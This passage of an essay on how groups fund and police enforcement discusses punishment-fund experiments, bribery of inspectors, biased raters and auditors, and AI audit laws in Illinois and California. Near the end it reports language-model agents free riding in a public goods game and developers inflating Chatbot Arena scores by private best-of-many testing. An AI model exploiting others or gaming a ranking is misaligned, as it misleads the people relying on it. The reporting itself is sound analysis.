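Communication was by far the most useful feature for predicting whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could talk to each other. The price and strength of punishment, which many earlier studies had examined, made almost no difference to the predictions.

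National norms can't explain these results, because Alsobay and colleagues drew all their participants from the same population. They suggest that players who can talk may agree on how much to contribute and whom to punish, which amounts to creating a norm, but their experiment doesn't test this. If they are right, punishment does need a shared norm, but a group can sometimes create one in a few minutes. Nobody has yet shown that letting players chat would have the same effect in a city with as much antisocial punishment as Athens.

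Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in southern Europe, in a place where antisocial punishment was already common. Antisocial punishment reduced cooperation in the standard game. But when the rules were changed so that the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially and left people better off.

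The two games have very different incentives. Suppose each member of a group receives 1.6 tokens for every token of the lowest contribution. The lowest contributor then gains 0.6 by contributing one more token, whereas in the standard game she loses 0.6. Punishment then only has to push people toward something that already benefits them. Many institutions can't change the task in this way, but some can. For example, requiring two inspectors to sign a report puts them in a similar position, because neither can rely on the other to do the work alone.

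### Courts and communities

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that courts and informal punishment are complements, each making the other more effective. Other researchers had argued that informal punishment often replaces courts where courts are weak. Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, built a model in which both can happen.

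In the model, people exchange some goods and services within a small community and others on a wider market. The government punishes cheating on the market and publishes the names of offenders, whose communities can then shun them, so a conviction harms an offender more than the fine alone would. As examples of such publicity, Jackson and Xing mention that courts in ancient China tattooed some offenders on the face and that American newspapers print police logs.

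Suppose a trader can gain 4 by cheating and has a 50 per cent chance of being convicted. If the only penalty is a fine of 5, her expected loss is 2.5, so she cheats. If her community also shuns her after a conviction, and its company is worth 6 to her, her expected loss rises to 5.5 and she stays honest.

Corruption weakens this arrangement by causing false convictions. If courts wrongly convict 10 per cent of honest traders, cheating raises the trader's chance of conviction from 10 to 50 per cent. This adds 4.4 to her expected costs, which is still enough to deter her. If the courts wrongly convict 20 per cent, cheating adds only 3.3, and she cheats. Her neighbours may also stop treating a conviction as evidence of guilt. If they no longer shun people the courts convict, cheating adds only 1.5. In Jackson and Xing's model, a small increase in corruption can therefore make enforcement collapse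 suddenly, and capturing the courts can also make the community's own sanctions useless.

Relying too much on formal enforcement can also weaken the community. People stay loyal to a community partly because they would otherwise lose the benefits of dealing with it. If cheap courts move most exchanges to the market, those benefits may become too small to keep people honest within the community, and cooperation there stops. Jackson and Xing cite studies finding that the introduction of a formal credit market can erode social ties.

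In the comparison of countries, a strong rule of law was associated with higher production everywhere, but the link was stronger where people felt they could count on their community's help. This fits the idea that the rule of law and community support complement each other. The comparison doesn't show whether they raised production or followed from it, since a richer country can afford better courts and its people may also trust their neighbours more.

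### Can institutions build the norms they need?

Punishment can sometimes work even where norms oppose it, so institutions can succeed in societies that lack suitable norms. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of the American South, where discrimination and racial slurs were very common in the late 1950s. Enforcing federal civil rights laws, which contradicted local norms, transformed behaviour and then the norms themselves, though it did not eliminate discrimination.

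Unlike most enforcers, the federal government could use courts and officials from outside the region, so it depended less on reports from white southerners who opposed the law. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, strong public enforcement or a large enough fine can produce full compliance even when most people would otherwise break the law. A village fund or a new rating site rarely has such power.

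A weaker enforcer may have to introduce a strict law gradually. Acemoglu and Jackson extended their model to successive generations, in which young people deal with older ones. If the government imposes a strict law suddenly, older people keep quiet about violations, because a young partner forced to obey would behave too differently from them. The young know this and ignore the law, and some law-breaking persists in later generations. If the government reaches the same law in small steps, each generation is willing to comply, and norms change with the law. The proof covers only cases in which people care much more about matching their partners than about their own preferences.

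In their column *Social norms and enforcement laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson use smoking as one example. They describe how governments banned it in restaurants and cinemas before extending the bans to offices, and how attitudes changed in the process. But people were also learning more about the harm that smoking does, so the laws may not explain all of the change.

Lane and two co-authors (2023) separated the effect of a law from other influences by comparing judgements of behaviour just above and below a legal limit. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.079 per cent is no safer than one at 0.081, so without a law people should judge them almost equally. Where the limit is 0.08, any sharp difference in how acceptable people find the two drivers is probably due to the law. In experiments with several such limits in the United Kingdom, the United States and China, they found that laws can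 shift perceived norms, meaning what people think others approve of. This doesn't show that laws make people more willing to report a neighbour.

A law can also discourage people by revealing what lawmakers think of them. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) treats the law as an expression of a society's values and argues that, for this reason, penalties should sometimes be softer. For example, a new, very large fine for tax evasion may suggest that most people are evading tax. Someone who used to pay because she thought everyone did may then stop.

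*Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) argues that when two norms are complements, a change in support for one spreads to the other. Cooperation and enforcement are probably complements, since people are more willing to report cheats when cheating is rare. A successful reform could therefore have larger effects than its designers expected. Losses of support can spread too. If people stop reporting offences because they distrust one corrupt official, honest conduct may decline even among those who never dealt with him.

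## Whether those who pay for enforcement are outcompeted

Shared norms can make people willing to support an institution, but somebody still has to pay for it. If only an established authority can collect the money, Hobbes was right on this point, and the other three answers to the regress work only where a state already exists. An institution can start without a state if people will fund enforcement without being forced to. But members who skip the fee earn more than those who pay it, which is the problem that undid the five neighbours' guard.

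### How a fund could start from nothing

Sigmund and colleagues asked whether a punishment fund could spread among people who care only about their own earnings and copy whoever earns more. In their simulations, groups of five drawn from a population of 100 can play a public goods game. A contribution costs 1 and gives the other players 3 in total. Paying into the fund costs another 0.7 and adds 0.7 to the fine on each free rider. Anyone can instead stay out of the game and earn 1.

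If all five players contribute and pay the fee, each nets 1.3. A free rider among four payers gains 3 from their contributions and loses 2.8 in fines, netting 0.2. A player who contributes but skips the fee nets 2 if the fund doesn't fine her, and loses 0.8 if it fines her as heavily as a free rider. As with the five neighbours, payers can avoid being outcompeted only if the fund also fines players who skip the fee.

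Getting enforcement started is harder. A lone payer in a group of free riders spends 1.7 and gets nothing back, so nobody copies him. Letting people stay out of the game gets around this. Free riders with nobody left to exploit earn 0, so they do better by staying out and earning 1. Once everyone is staying out, a person who becomes willing to play and pay for enforcement finds no partners, so no game takes place and he still earns 1. If a second such person appears by chance, the two earn 1.3 each whenever they meet, and others begin to copy them.

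The table shows who prevails in the long run when people always copy higher earners and rarely try something new. The percentages are for a population of 100.

| Available punishment | Non-payers escape fines | Non-payers are fined too |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | 14% pay into the fund | Everyone pays into the fund |
| Peer punishment only | 94% punish | 94% punish |
| Both | 95% use peer punishment | Everyone pays into the fund |

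If people cannot stay out of the game, free riders take over under either kind of punishment.

Peer punishment does well in this model because it reduces punishers' payoffs only slightly, but it sometimes breaks down when second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, become common. Free riders then exploit these contributors, people drop out, and the process begins again. The fund is more stable but reduces payoffs more, since its members net 1.3 each when they could have had 2.

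Enforcement in this model needs no earlier authority, but payments turn into fines automatically, and nobody punishes contributors out of spite. The population must also be small enough for chance to bring the first few payers together. According to *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, a fund cannot start this way in a very large population. There, contributors, free riders and people who stay out replace each other in an endless cycle. A rare payer earns what other contributors earn minus the fee, so payers die out over the whole cycle.

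The paper's solution is a second fund that rewards contributors. An outside sponsor tops up the donations, as in a matched charity appeal, and people who also pay for punishment get a larger share. This bonus lets people who pay for punishment spread even when they are rare. Once they are common, they earn more than the donors to the reward fund, which then disappears. The paper compares this to subsidies for green cars that expire after people have changed their habits. The sponsor needs much less power than a sovereign because it doesn't have to be able to punish anyone, but it must exist before the punishment fund and be willing to spend money on it.

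A fund also has to persuade people that not paying is an offence. Sasaki and colleagues speculate that the first punisher might pick on an outcast whom nobody will defend. Onlookers tend to infer a crime from a punishment, so they may conclude that the outcast did something wrong, and a rule that nobody had agreed to takes shape. The first punishment would then be unjust, because the outcast had broken no rule.

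### Copying the neighbours

People usually deal with the same few others, which can help a fund survive even if nobody can opt out. In Perc's model, where players on a grid copy successful neighbours, contributors can protect themselves from free riders by forming clusters. Without punishment, they survive only if the game multiplies contributions by more than 3.74. If fines are large enough, players who pay into the fund sustain cooperation at lower multipliers.

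Payers still beat non-payers only if the fine for not paying exceeds the fee, and it can take a long time to see which group is winning. In two of Perc's runs, with fines just below and just above the critical level, the populations looked the same after 100 rounds of updating. By 10,000 rounds, the population with the lower fine had lost all its payers, and the one with the higher fine had lost all its non-payers. A real fund might therefore look healthy for years while slowly losing its supporters.

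However, Perc's model assumes much of what a new institution would have to achieve. Fines reach every offender on the grid, however few people pay for enforcement, and the fund can run a deficit, which Perc suggests it might cover with loans or lobbying. An established state can do both, but five neighbours with a new guard probably can't. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, by contrast, the fine shrinks as fewer people pay for enforcement.

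Another way to pay for punishment is to choose who pays by lot. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, studied a game in which some randomly chosen contributors in each group must cover the cost of fining its free riders. A single punisher facing four free riders pays four times what each of them is fined.

In one set of simulations on a grid, free riders won when every contributor had to punish, because contributors next to large groups of free riders ran out of resources. Free riders also remained widespread when nobody punished. They disappeared when each contributor had a 50 per cent chance of having to punish. Contributors who didn't have to punish in a given turn could recover while others kept up the threat of punishment.

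This worked only because contributors took random turns punishing. When some contributors always punished and others never did, the two types drifted into separate clusters, and free riders beat both. If players meet at random instead of on a grid, the lottery works only when more than half the population contributes from the start. Chen and colleagues also assume that everyone whose turn comes up accepts the cost of punishing. Jury service is similar, but courts can penalize people who don't turn up.

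### Moving to the group with sanctions

In 2006, the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment on whether people would choose to live under sanctions. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, every player chose a community with sanctions or one without. Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to their community's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members.

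Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the community with sanctions, players could spend these on each other, and each token spent either gave another player 1 token or took 3 away. Each player would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed.

Only 37 per cent of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. These players earned less at first because they spent heavily on punishment. But free riders soon began to contribute, and the community with sanctions became richer than the one without. By the last round, 93 per cent of players had joined it.

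Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2019 and 2021 with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The table compares the original results with those from four of the new laboratories.

| Study or laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last-round earnings with sanctions | Last-round earnings without |
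|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 experiment | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The main result met all of Lo Iacono and colleagues' replication criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford and Warsaw, the community with sanctions was not significantly richer at the end. Players' initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate. In every new laboratory, more than half chose them in the first round. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold in places with different cultural traditions. In cities where antisocial punishment is common, the community with sanctions might never become richer than the one without.

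The people who paid for enforcement in these experiments were a minority, but they were not outcompeted. Only about a fifth of the high contributors in the original experiment punished low contributors. Punishing cost them less and less as free riding declined. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) also tested a community whose members could reward but not punish. Its contributions started fairly high and then fell to low levels, perhaps because contributors mostly rewarded each other and free riders had no reason to change.

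These results support the view that competition favours honest institutions, but they concern peer punishment. The experimenters provided the means to punish for free, and members paid for punishment only when they punished someone, whereas a court or a police force needs a regular budget.

### Paying for the police

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, tested Sigmund and colleagues' model with real money. Players in twenty groups of five could each contribute €0.50 to a pool, which was multiplied by 3.1 and divided among the participants. Anyone could stay out and take €0.40 instead. Six groups could use only peer punishment, six could use only a punishment fund, which the experimenters called the police, and eight could use both.

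Peer punishers paid €0.50 to fine someone €1 after seeing what each player had contributed. Police supporters paid €0.50 per round before anyone knew whether there would be free riders, and each supporter added €1 to every offender's fine. After two practice games, the groups played 25 rounds. Contributors who did not pay for punishment went unpunished in the first 10 rounds but faced the same fines as free riders in the last 15.

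In the groups with both options, support for the police rose sharply after the change, and peer punishment almost vanished. Over the last 10 rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5 per cent of the time. This matches the model. However, the model also predicts that peer punishers should win when non-payers escape fines, yet players already used the police slightly more than peer punishment before the change.

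The last rounds are weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title that people prefer the police. A player who skipped the €0.50 fee when four others paid it faced a €4 fine. The experimenters had also made the rule that non-payers would be fined, so the players had not chosen it.

The police were expensive too. Players would have earned €1.05 per round if everyone had contributed without any punishment, and €0.55 if everyone had also paid for the police. They averaged about €0.51 under the fund. Traulsen and colleagues had deliberately set the cost high to see whether players would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one. They concluded that the players would have been better off replacing the police with peer punishment.

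*Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, by Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, argues that a central fund avoids an endless regress of fines, in which people who don't help to fine non-payers must be fined too, and so on. A single fee pays for fining both rule-breakers and people who don't pay for enforcement, so nobody can support one kind of fine and skip the other. Extending an existing police force to tax evaders should also be fairly cheap. If this is right, the regress in funding stops at the second level. A regress remains in keeping the police honest, because the fee doesn't stop them from taking bribes.

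### One vote or many moves

This left open whether people would choose a fund that fines non-payers. Hilbe and colleagues tested this in November 2012 with 125 first-year biology students in Kiel, Germany, again in groups of five. The game was similar, but one taxpayer was enough to establish the police, and taxpayers shared most of the cost. The lenient rule fined only free riders, and a lone taxpayer under it paid €0.50. The strict rule also fined non-payers, and five taxpayers under it paid €0.15 each. The fine was €1 per offence, however many people paid the tax.

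Every group first played under both rules. In the second block of practice rounds, students under the strict rule earned an average of €0.86 per round and 96.5 per cent contributed, compared with €0.63 and 61.4 per cent under the lenient rule. They then played 15 rounds in which they could choose the rule. In ten groups, each student picked a rule every round and played only with others who had picked the same one. The other fifteen groups each held a single secret ballot, and the majority's choice applied to the whole group for all 15 rounds.

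| | Free movement | One binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that first chose the strict rule | 2 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| Share of choices or play under the strict rule, all 15 rounds | 35.6% | 80% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.64 | €0.86 |

All ten groups with free movement had earned more under the strict rule during practice, so they didn't lack information. In questionnaires, students from these groups said they had hoped that everyone would play fair and no police would be needed, but none of the groups managed this.

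Part of the explanation is that voters and movers face different choices. A voter compares how a whole group does under each rule, and the practice rounds had shown that groups earned more under the strict one. A mover chooses only her own community, taking the others' positions as given. Suppose two students are in the strict community and three are in the lenient one, where all three contribute but only one pays the tax. The two in the strict community each pay a tax of €0.30 and net €0.75. If one of them moves to the lenient community and contributes there, she can leave the tax to the student already paying it and net €1.05. The student she leaves behind has nobody to play with and gets €0.40.

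Going back is difficult for the same reason. When all five are in the lenient community, the first to leave gets €0.40, even if all five would earn more by leaving together. Free movement therefore rewards people for using up a police force that others pay for and penalizes anyone who tries to start a better one alone.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that the vote also made students think further ahead, because it was binding for 15 rounds, and think about the group, because it bound the others too. Their experiment can't separate these effects, since it changed both who decided and how often. Letting each student choose a community once, for all 15 rounds, would show how much of the difference came from commitment alone.

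The students who could move learned to choose the strict rule, with the share choosing it rising from 19.6 per cent in the first five rounds to 54.8 per cent in the last five. The share paying tax rose slightly more. With 30 rounds, as in Gürerk's experiment, most might have ended up under the strict rule. But a real institution has to pay its staff while people learn, and only 18.4 per cent of the students paid tax in the first five rounds.

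Competition among institutions can favour sanctions against free riders while discouraging the fees that fund them. Joining the stricter community was free in Gürerk's experiment, but in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment it required a fee that people could avoid elsewhere. An institution that competes for individual members has a reason to be lenient about fees, even if all its members would vote to make them compulsory.

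The vote doesn't show that people can create compulsory fees without an existing authority. The experimenters applied the result, collected the fines and prevented anyone from leaving for a more lenient group. Real voters would need someone able to do the same. That is a smaller task than Hobbes gave his sovereign, since the majority chose the rule, but if a group can't enforce the vote, its members can again move freely between groups.

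### Language models in the same game

Between January and March 2025, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of Gürerk's game with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, with the same 20 tokens, multiplier and sanctions as the human players. The instructions described the rules but gave the agents no goal. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

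| Model | Chose the community with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 42.9% | 9.3 | 43.7 |
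| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less on average, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. When explaining its choices, o1-mini often wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. But the reasoning models differed a lot. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always chose sanctions and never free rode. At high effort, it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have received if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from a single run each, and the others from five.

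Even when a large share of a model's agents join the community with sanctions, they may not spend tokens on enforcement. Human players punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o almost never punished, but its agents never free rode, so its willingness to punish free riders was largely untested. Rewards also let agents take part in sanctioning without destroying tokens, because they only move tokens from one agent to another.

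The agents could not communicate, and each played only with copies of the same model, so the results provide little evidence about mixed groups in which some agents try to exploit others. The sanctions were peer punishments and rewards, so no agent had to decide whether to pay into a fund in advance. All nine versions date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced them. The experiment shows that models can differ widely in which institutions they choose, but it is poor evidence about what current models would do.

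## Whether captured enforcers are found out and replaced

A group that can pay its police still has to keep them honest. In the experiments on funding, the experimenters levied the fines, so nobody had a chance to take a bribe. Real enforcers do, and how long they stay captured depends on how likely someone is to notice and what they lose if someone does.

### What it takes to refuse a bribe

The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, treated corruption as a choice between a bribe today and a good job tomorrow. Suppose an inspector catches an offender who faces a fine of F. The offender gains by paying any bribe smaller than F. If the inspector takes it, someone finds out with probability q. He then loses V, the value of keeping his office, and pays a penalty P. His expected loss is q(V + P), so he will refuse every bribe the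 offender might offer only if

q(V + P) ≥ F.

If the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.2, V + P must be at least 500. V is what the job is worth to the inspector beyond his next best option. If the job pays 40 a year more than he could earn elsewhere and his discount factor is 0.9, V is 360, so the penalty P must be at least 140. In his last year before retirement, V is close to zero, so the penalty must be about 500.

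Becker and Stigler's main remedy was to pay enforcers more and monitor them. They also considered a bond that an enforcer posts on taking office and forfeits for misconduct, which gives him a reason to behave until his last day on the job. According to study notes on Becker and Stigler (1974), they also proposed letting enforcers share in the compensation that victims claim. An inspector who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe, but, like Strulovici's monitors, he may accuse innocent people.

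### Larger stakes

The table shows how much an enforcer must stand to lose before he will refuse any bribe.

| Chance of detection | V + P needed when the fine is 100 | V + P needed when the fine is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

Capture becomes more likely as the stakes grow, because the bribe an offender will pay depends on what he could lose, which may be a whole business, while the inspector's risk depends on an ordinary salary and career. Even certain detection will not prevent capture if the decision is worth more to the offender than keeping the job and avoiding the penalty are worth to the inspector. The same is true of anyone with a decision to sell, including a voter.

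The number of cases matters too. An inspector who handles ten fines of 100 between two reviews could collect up to 1,000 while risking detection only once.

Raising the fine can therefore backfire. If the inspector runs no risk and splits the gain evenly with the offender, a fine of 100 becomes a bribe of 50, which deters less. Doubling the fine raises the bribe to 100, but it also doubles the expected loss needed to keep an inspector honest, so some inspectors who used to be honest will start taking bribes. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, warn that raising fines may not make up for bribery.

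They also point out that fighting corruption can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop the bribes. If the inspector's expected loss from taking a bribe is 60, he won't accept less, so the offender pays at least 60 for breaking the rule. A penalty for offering bribes would raise the offender's costs further.

### Who does the detecting

The 20 per cent chance of detection depends on someone checking the inspector, and that person can take bribes as well. The sums needed to keep people honest then grow at each level, as in Strulovici's chain of monitors. If everyone has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, an inspector with 500 at stake needs a supervisor with 2,500 at stake, who in turn needs a supervisor with 12,500 at stake.

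Adding watchers at the same level works better. If five people each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a bribe, the chance that at least one does is about 67 per cent, and the inspector needs only about 149 at stake. He would also have to pay everyone who noticed to keep quiet. But if all five rely on the same accounts, one forged page can fool them all.

Bribery is hard to detect partly because both sides want it kept secret. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes corruption as competition between different scales of cooperation. An official and the person who bribes him cooperate at the expense of a larger group, whose members may not know they have lost anything.

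People also tend to monitor an institution less when it is honest. *Social Evolution Leads to Persistent Corruption* (2019), by Joung-Hun Lee and three co-authors, models players who can pay to monitor the institution that punishes free riders. While the institution is honest, monitoring looks like a waste of money, so players skip it. Corruption then breaks out and cooperation collapses. The resulting swings either continue or gradually die down. Lee and colleagues conclude that corruption is endemic and that transparency is a major factor in reducing it.

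Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, got a more hopeful result, starting from societies in which corrupt punishers keep everyone else cooperating while free riding themselves. Small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilize such a society and let honest punishers spread, even if some people have more power than others. The resulting honest society is very stable, and its members are better off. But somebody has to keep making the payments, and many students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment left that to others.

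### When transparency backfired

*Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) tested transparency in a laboratory public goods game in which one player acted as leader and could punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader money, which the leader could accept.

In a public goods game, the possibility of bribery reduced contributions by 25 per cent. Giving leaders more power to punish usually raises contributions in such games, but here it lowered them, perhaps because a stronger leader can demand a larger bribe. Players who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more willing to accept bribes.

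The researchers then tried ways to reduce corruption, including showing players some or all of what the leader did. Nautilus reports that these measures raised contributions when leaders were strong or when the public good was very profitable. When leaders were weak and the public good was less profitable, full transparency had no effect, and partial transparency lowered contributions below their level in the ordinary bribery game.

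The bribery condition suggests one explanation. Detection deters an enforcer only if it harms him. Learning that the leader was corrupt did not by itself give players a way to punish him, but they could contribute less. A public report on a corrupt police force might have the same effect in a town that cannot dismiss its officers.

### Raters paid by the people they rate

A rating agency's ordinary fee can corrupt it as a secret bribe would. Suppose an agency has 20 equally valuable clients and one of them deserves a bad rating. The agency loses a twentieth of its business if it rates that client honestly, because the client leaves for a more generous rival, but it loses all 20 clients if it inflates the rating and someone exposes it. Inflating the rating is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent.

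If ten of the 20 clients deserve bad ratings, the agency would lose half its business by issuing honest ratings, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter it from inflating them. An agency is therefore most tempted to inflate ratings when problems are widespread, which is also when honest ratings would be most useful.

The calculation treats the agency as one person, which can make the agency look safer than it is. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The partners in charge of the Enron account depended on that income far more than the firm did. Andersen lost nearly all its business in 2002, but by then Enron's shareholders had lost their money.

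Credit ratings followed a similar course before the financial crisis. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The issuers of these securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. However, the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so not every bad rating was a favour to a client.

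Customer reviews avoid this conflict, since the seller doesn't pay the reviewer, but sellers can write reviews themselves. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier's *Promotional Reviews* (2014) compared the same hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only customers who had booked through the site could. Small independent hotels, which had the most to gain from faking, had relatively more good reviews on TripAdvisor, and their neighbours had relatively more bad ones. Expedia's rule makes cheating expensive without identifying the cheats, because each fake review costs at least the price of a room.

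### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires some industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report honestly if the plants no longer chose and paid them.

The two-year trial covered 473 plants, and 233 of them entered the new system, according to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programmes. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. The new system changed several things at once:

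- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the real figures.

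Random assignment and central payment changed the bribery condition because an honest auditor no longer lost a client, and the repeat visits changed it by raising the chance of detection. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all at once. But the researchers drew the auditors from the same profession that had been producing false reports, and different incentives were enough to change what they wrote.

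The reform needed a central body to assign the auditors and collect the money, but this body did not have to measure pollution or punish plants. A corrupt body could have sent lenient auditors to favoured plants. Random assignment makes that easier to spot, because an outsider can check whether the assignments look random.

### Rankings of AI models

AI developers compete for places on public rankings. One of the most popular has been Chatbot Arena, where a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may tune their models to the kinds of question and format popular there.

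*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions with a true score of 1,200, but chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 20 points. If the developer submits one version, it can expect a score of 1,200, but if it submits all ten and publishes the highest, it can expect about 1,231. A company that asks three credit rating agencies for an opinion and hires the most favourable one gains in the same way.

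In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means users can be expected to prefer the higher-ranked model about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own models to the real site and found that even identical or nearly identical versions could gain from the policy.

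The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed the paper's analysis, replying that all developers were welcome to submit more models, so a developer that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. Private testing has some merit, since versions often differ in quality and users benefit if a developer releases the best one. New votes after the release would also correct a score that was mostly luck. But neither point is a reason to hide how many versions a developer tried. If the site published the number, readers could discount the score themselves.

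Competition for scores may not corrupt everyone completely. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* models people who compete on a measured score that only partly reflects the real goal. In an earlier model of this kind, the worst practices took over. In the newer model, when people also cared about the goal itself, corruption remained substantial, but they did not give up the goal entirely.

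### Who will audit AI companies

In 2026, Illinois and California both passed laws on independent AI audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's laws, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Both states' laws still allow the company being audited to choose its auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of very large AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who hopes for repeat business has the same problem as the rating agency with 20 clients.

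The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following a safety framework the developer writes for itself. The developer must give the auditor access to the necessary documents, but may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report and sends the same version to the state. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report, and it doesn't provide for anyone to repeat part of the audit.

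California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and lets members of the public report them for misconduct, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the state board that already licenses accountants investigates instead.

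Neither AB 1405 nor its companion law, SB 813, requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. But under SB 813, an audit may count in a company's favour if someone sues it over harm from its AI. This gives companies a reason to buy audits, but also to prefer lenient ones. A separate law does require child safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

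| | Gujarat's trial system | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer | The company |
| Who checks the auditor's work | An independent agency repeats a sample of readings | Nobody is required to | The state can investigate alleged violations |
| What a bad auditor can lose | The accuracy bonus | Nothing specified in the law | Registration |

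A job offer can also work as a delayed bribe. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

Illinois already has part of what it would need to copy the Gujarat system, because large developers must share the cost of administering its law. The state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment might be difficult at first, since few firms know how to audit an advanced AI developer.

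Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI audits than in Gujarat, where a second team could visit the same chimney two weeks later. A second AI auditor would need access to the same models and internal records, and might still disagree with the first about whether a safeguard was adequate. A state could instead test auditors the way Rahman proposed testing monitors, by arranging for a developer to plant a known violation in its records.

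California may soon go further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring forward parts of the new system and to report by 16 November on whether auditors should work inside AI companies. An auditor on site would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. But she would also spend every day with the people she has to report on, and if the company paid her, it could replace her with someone it liked better.

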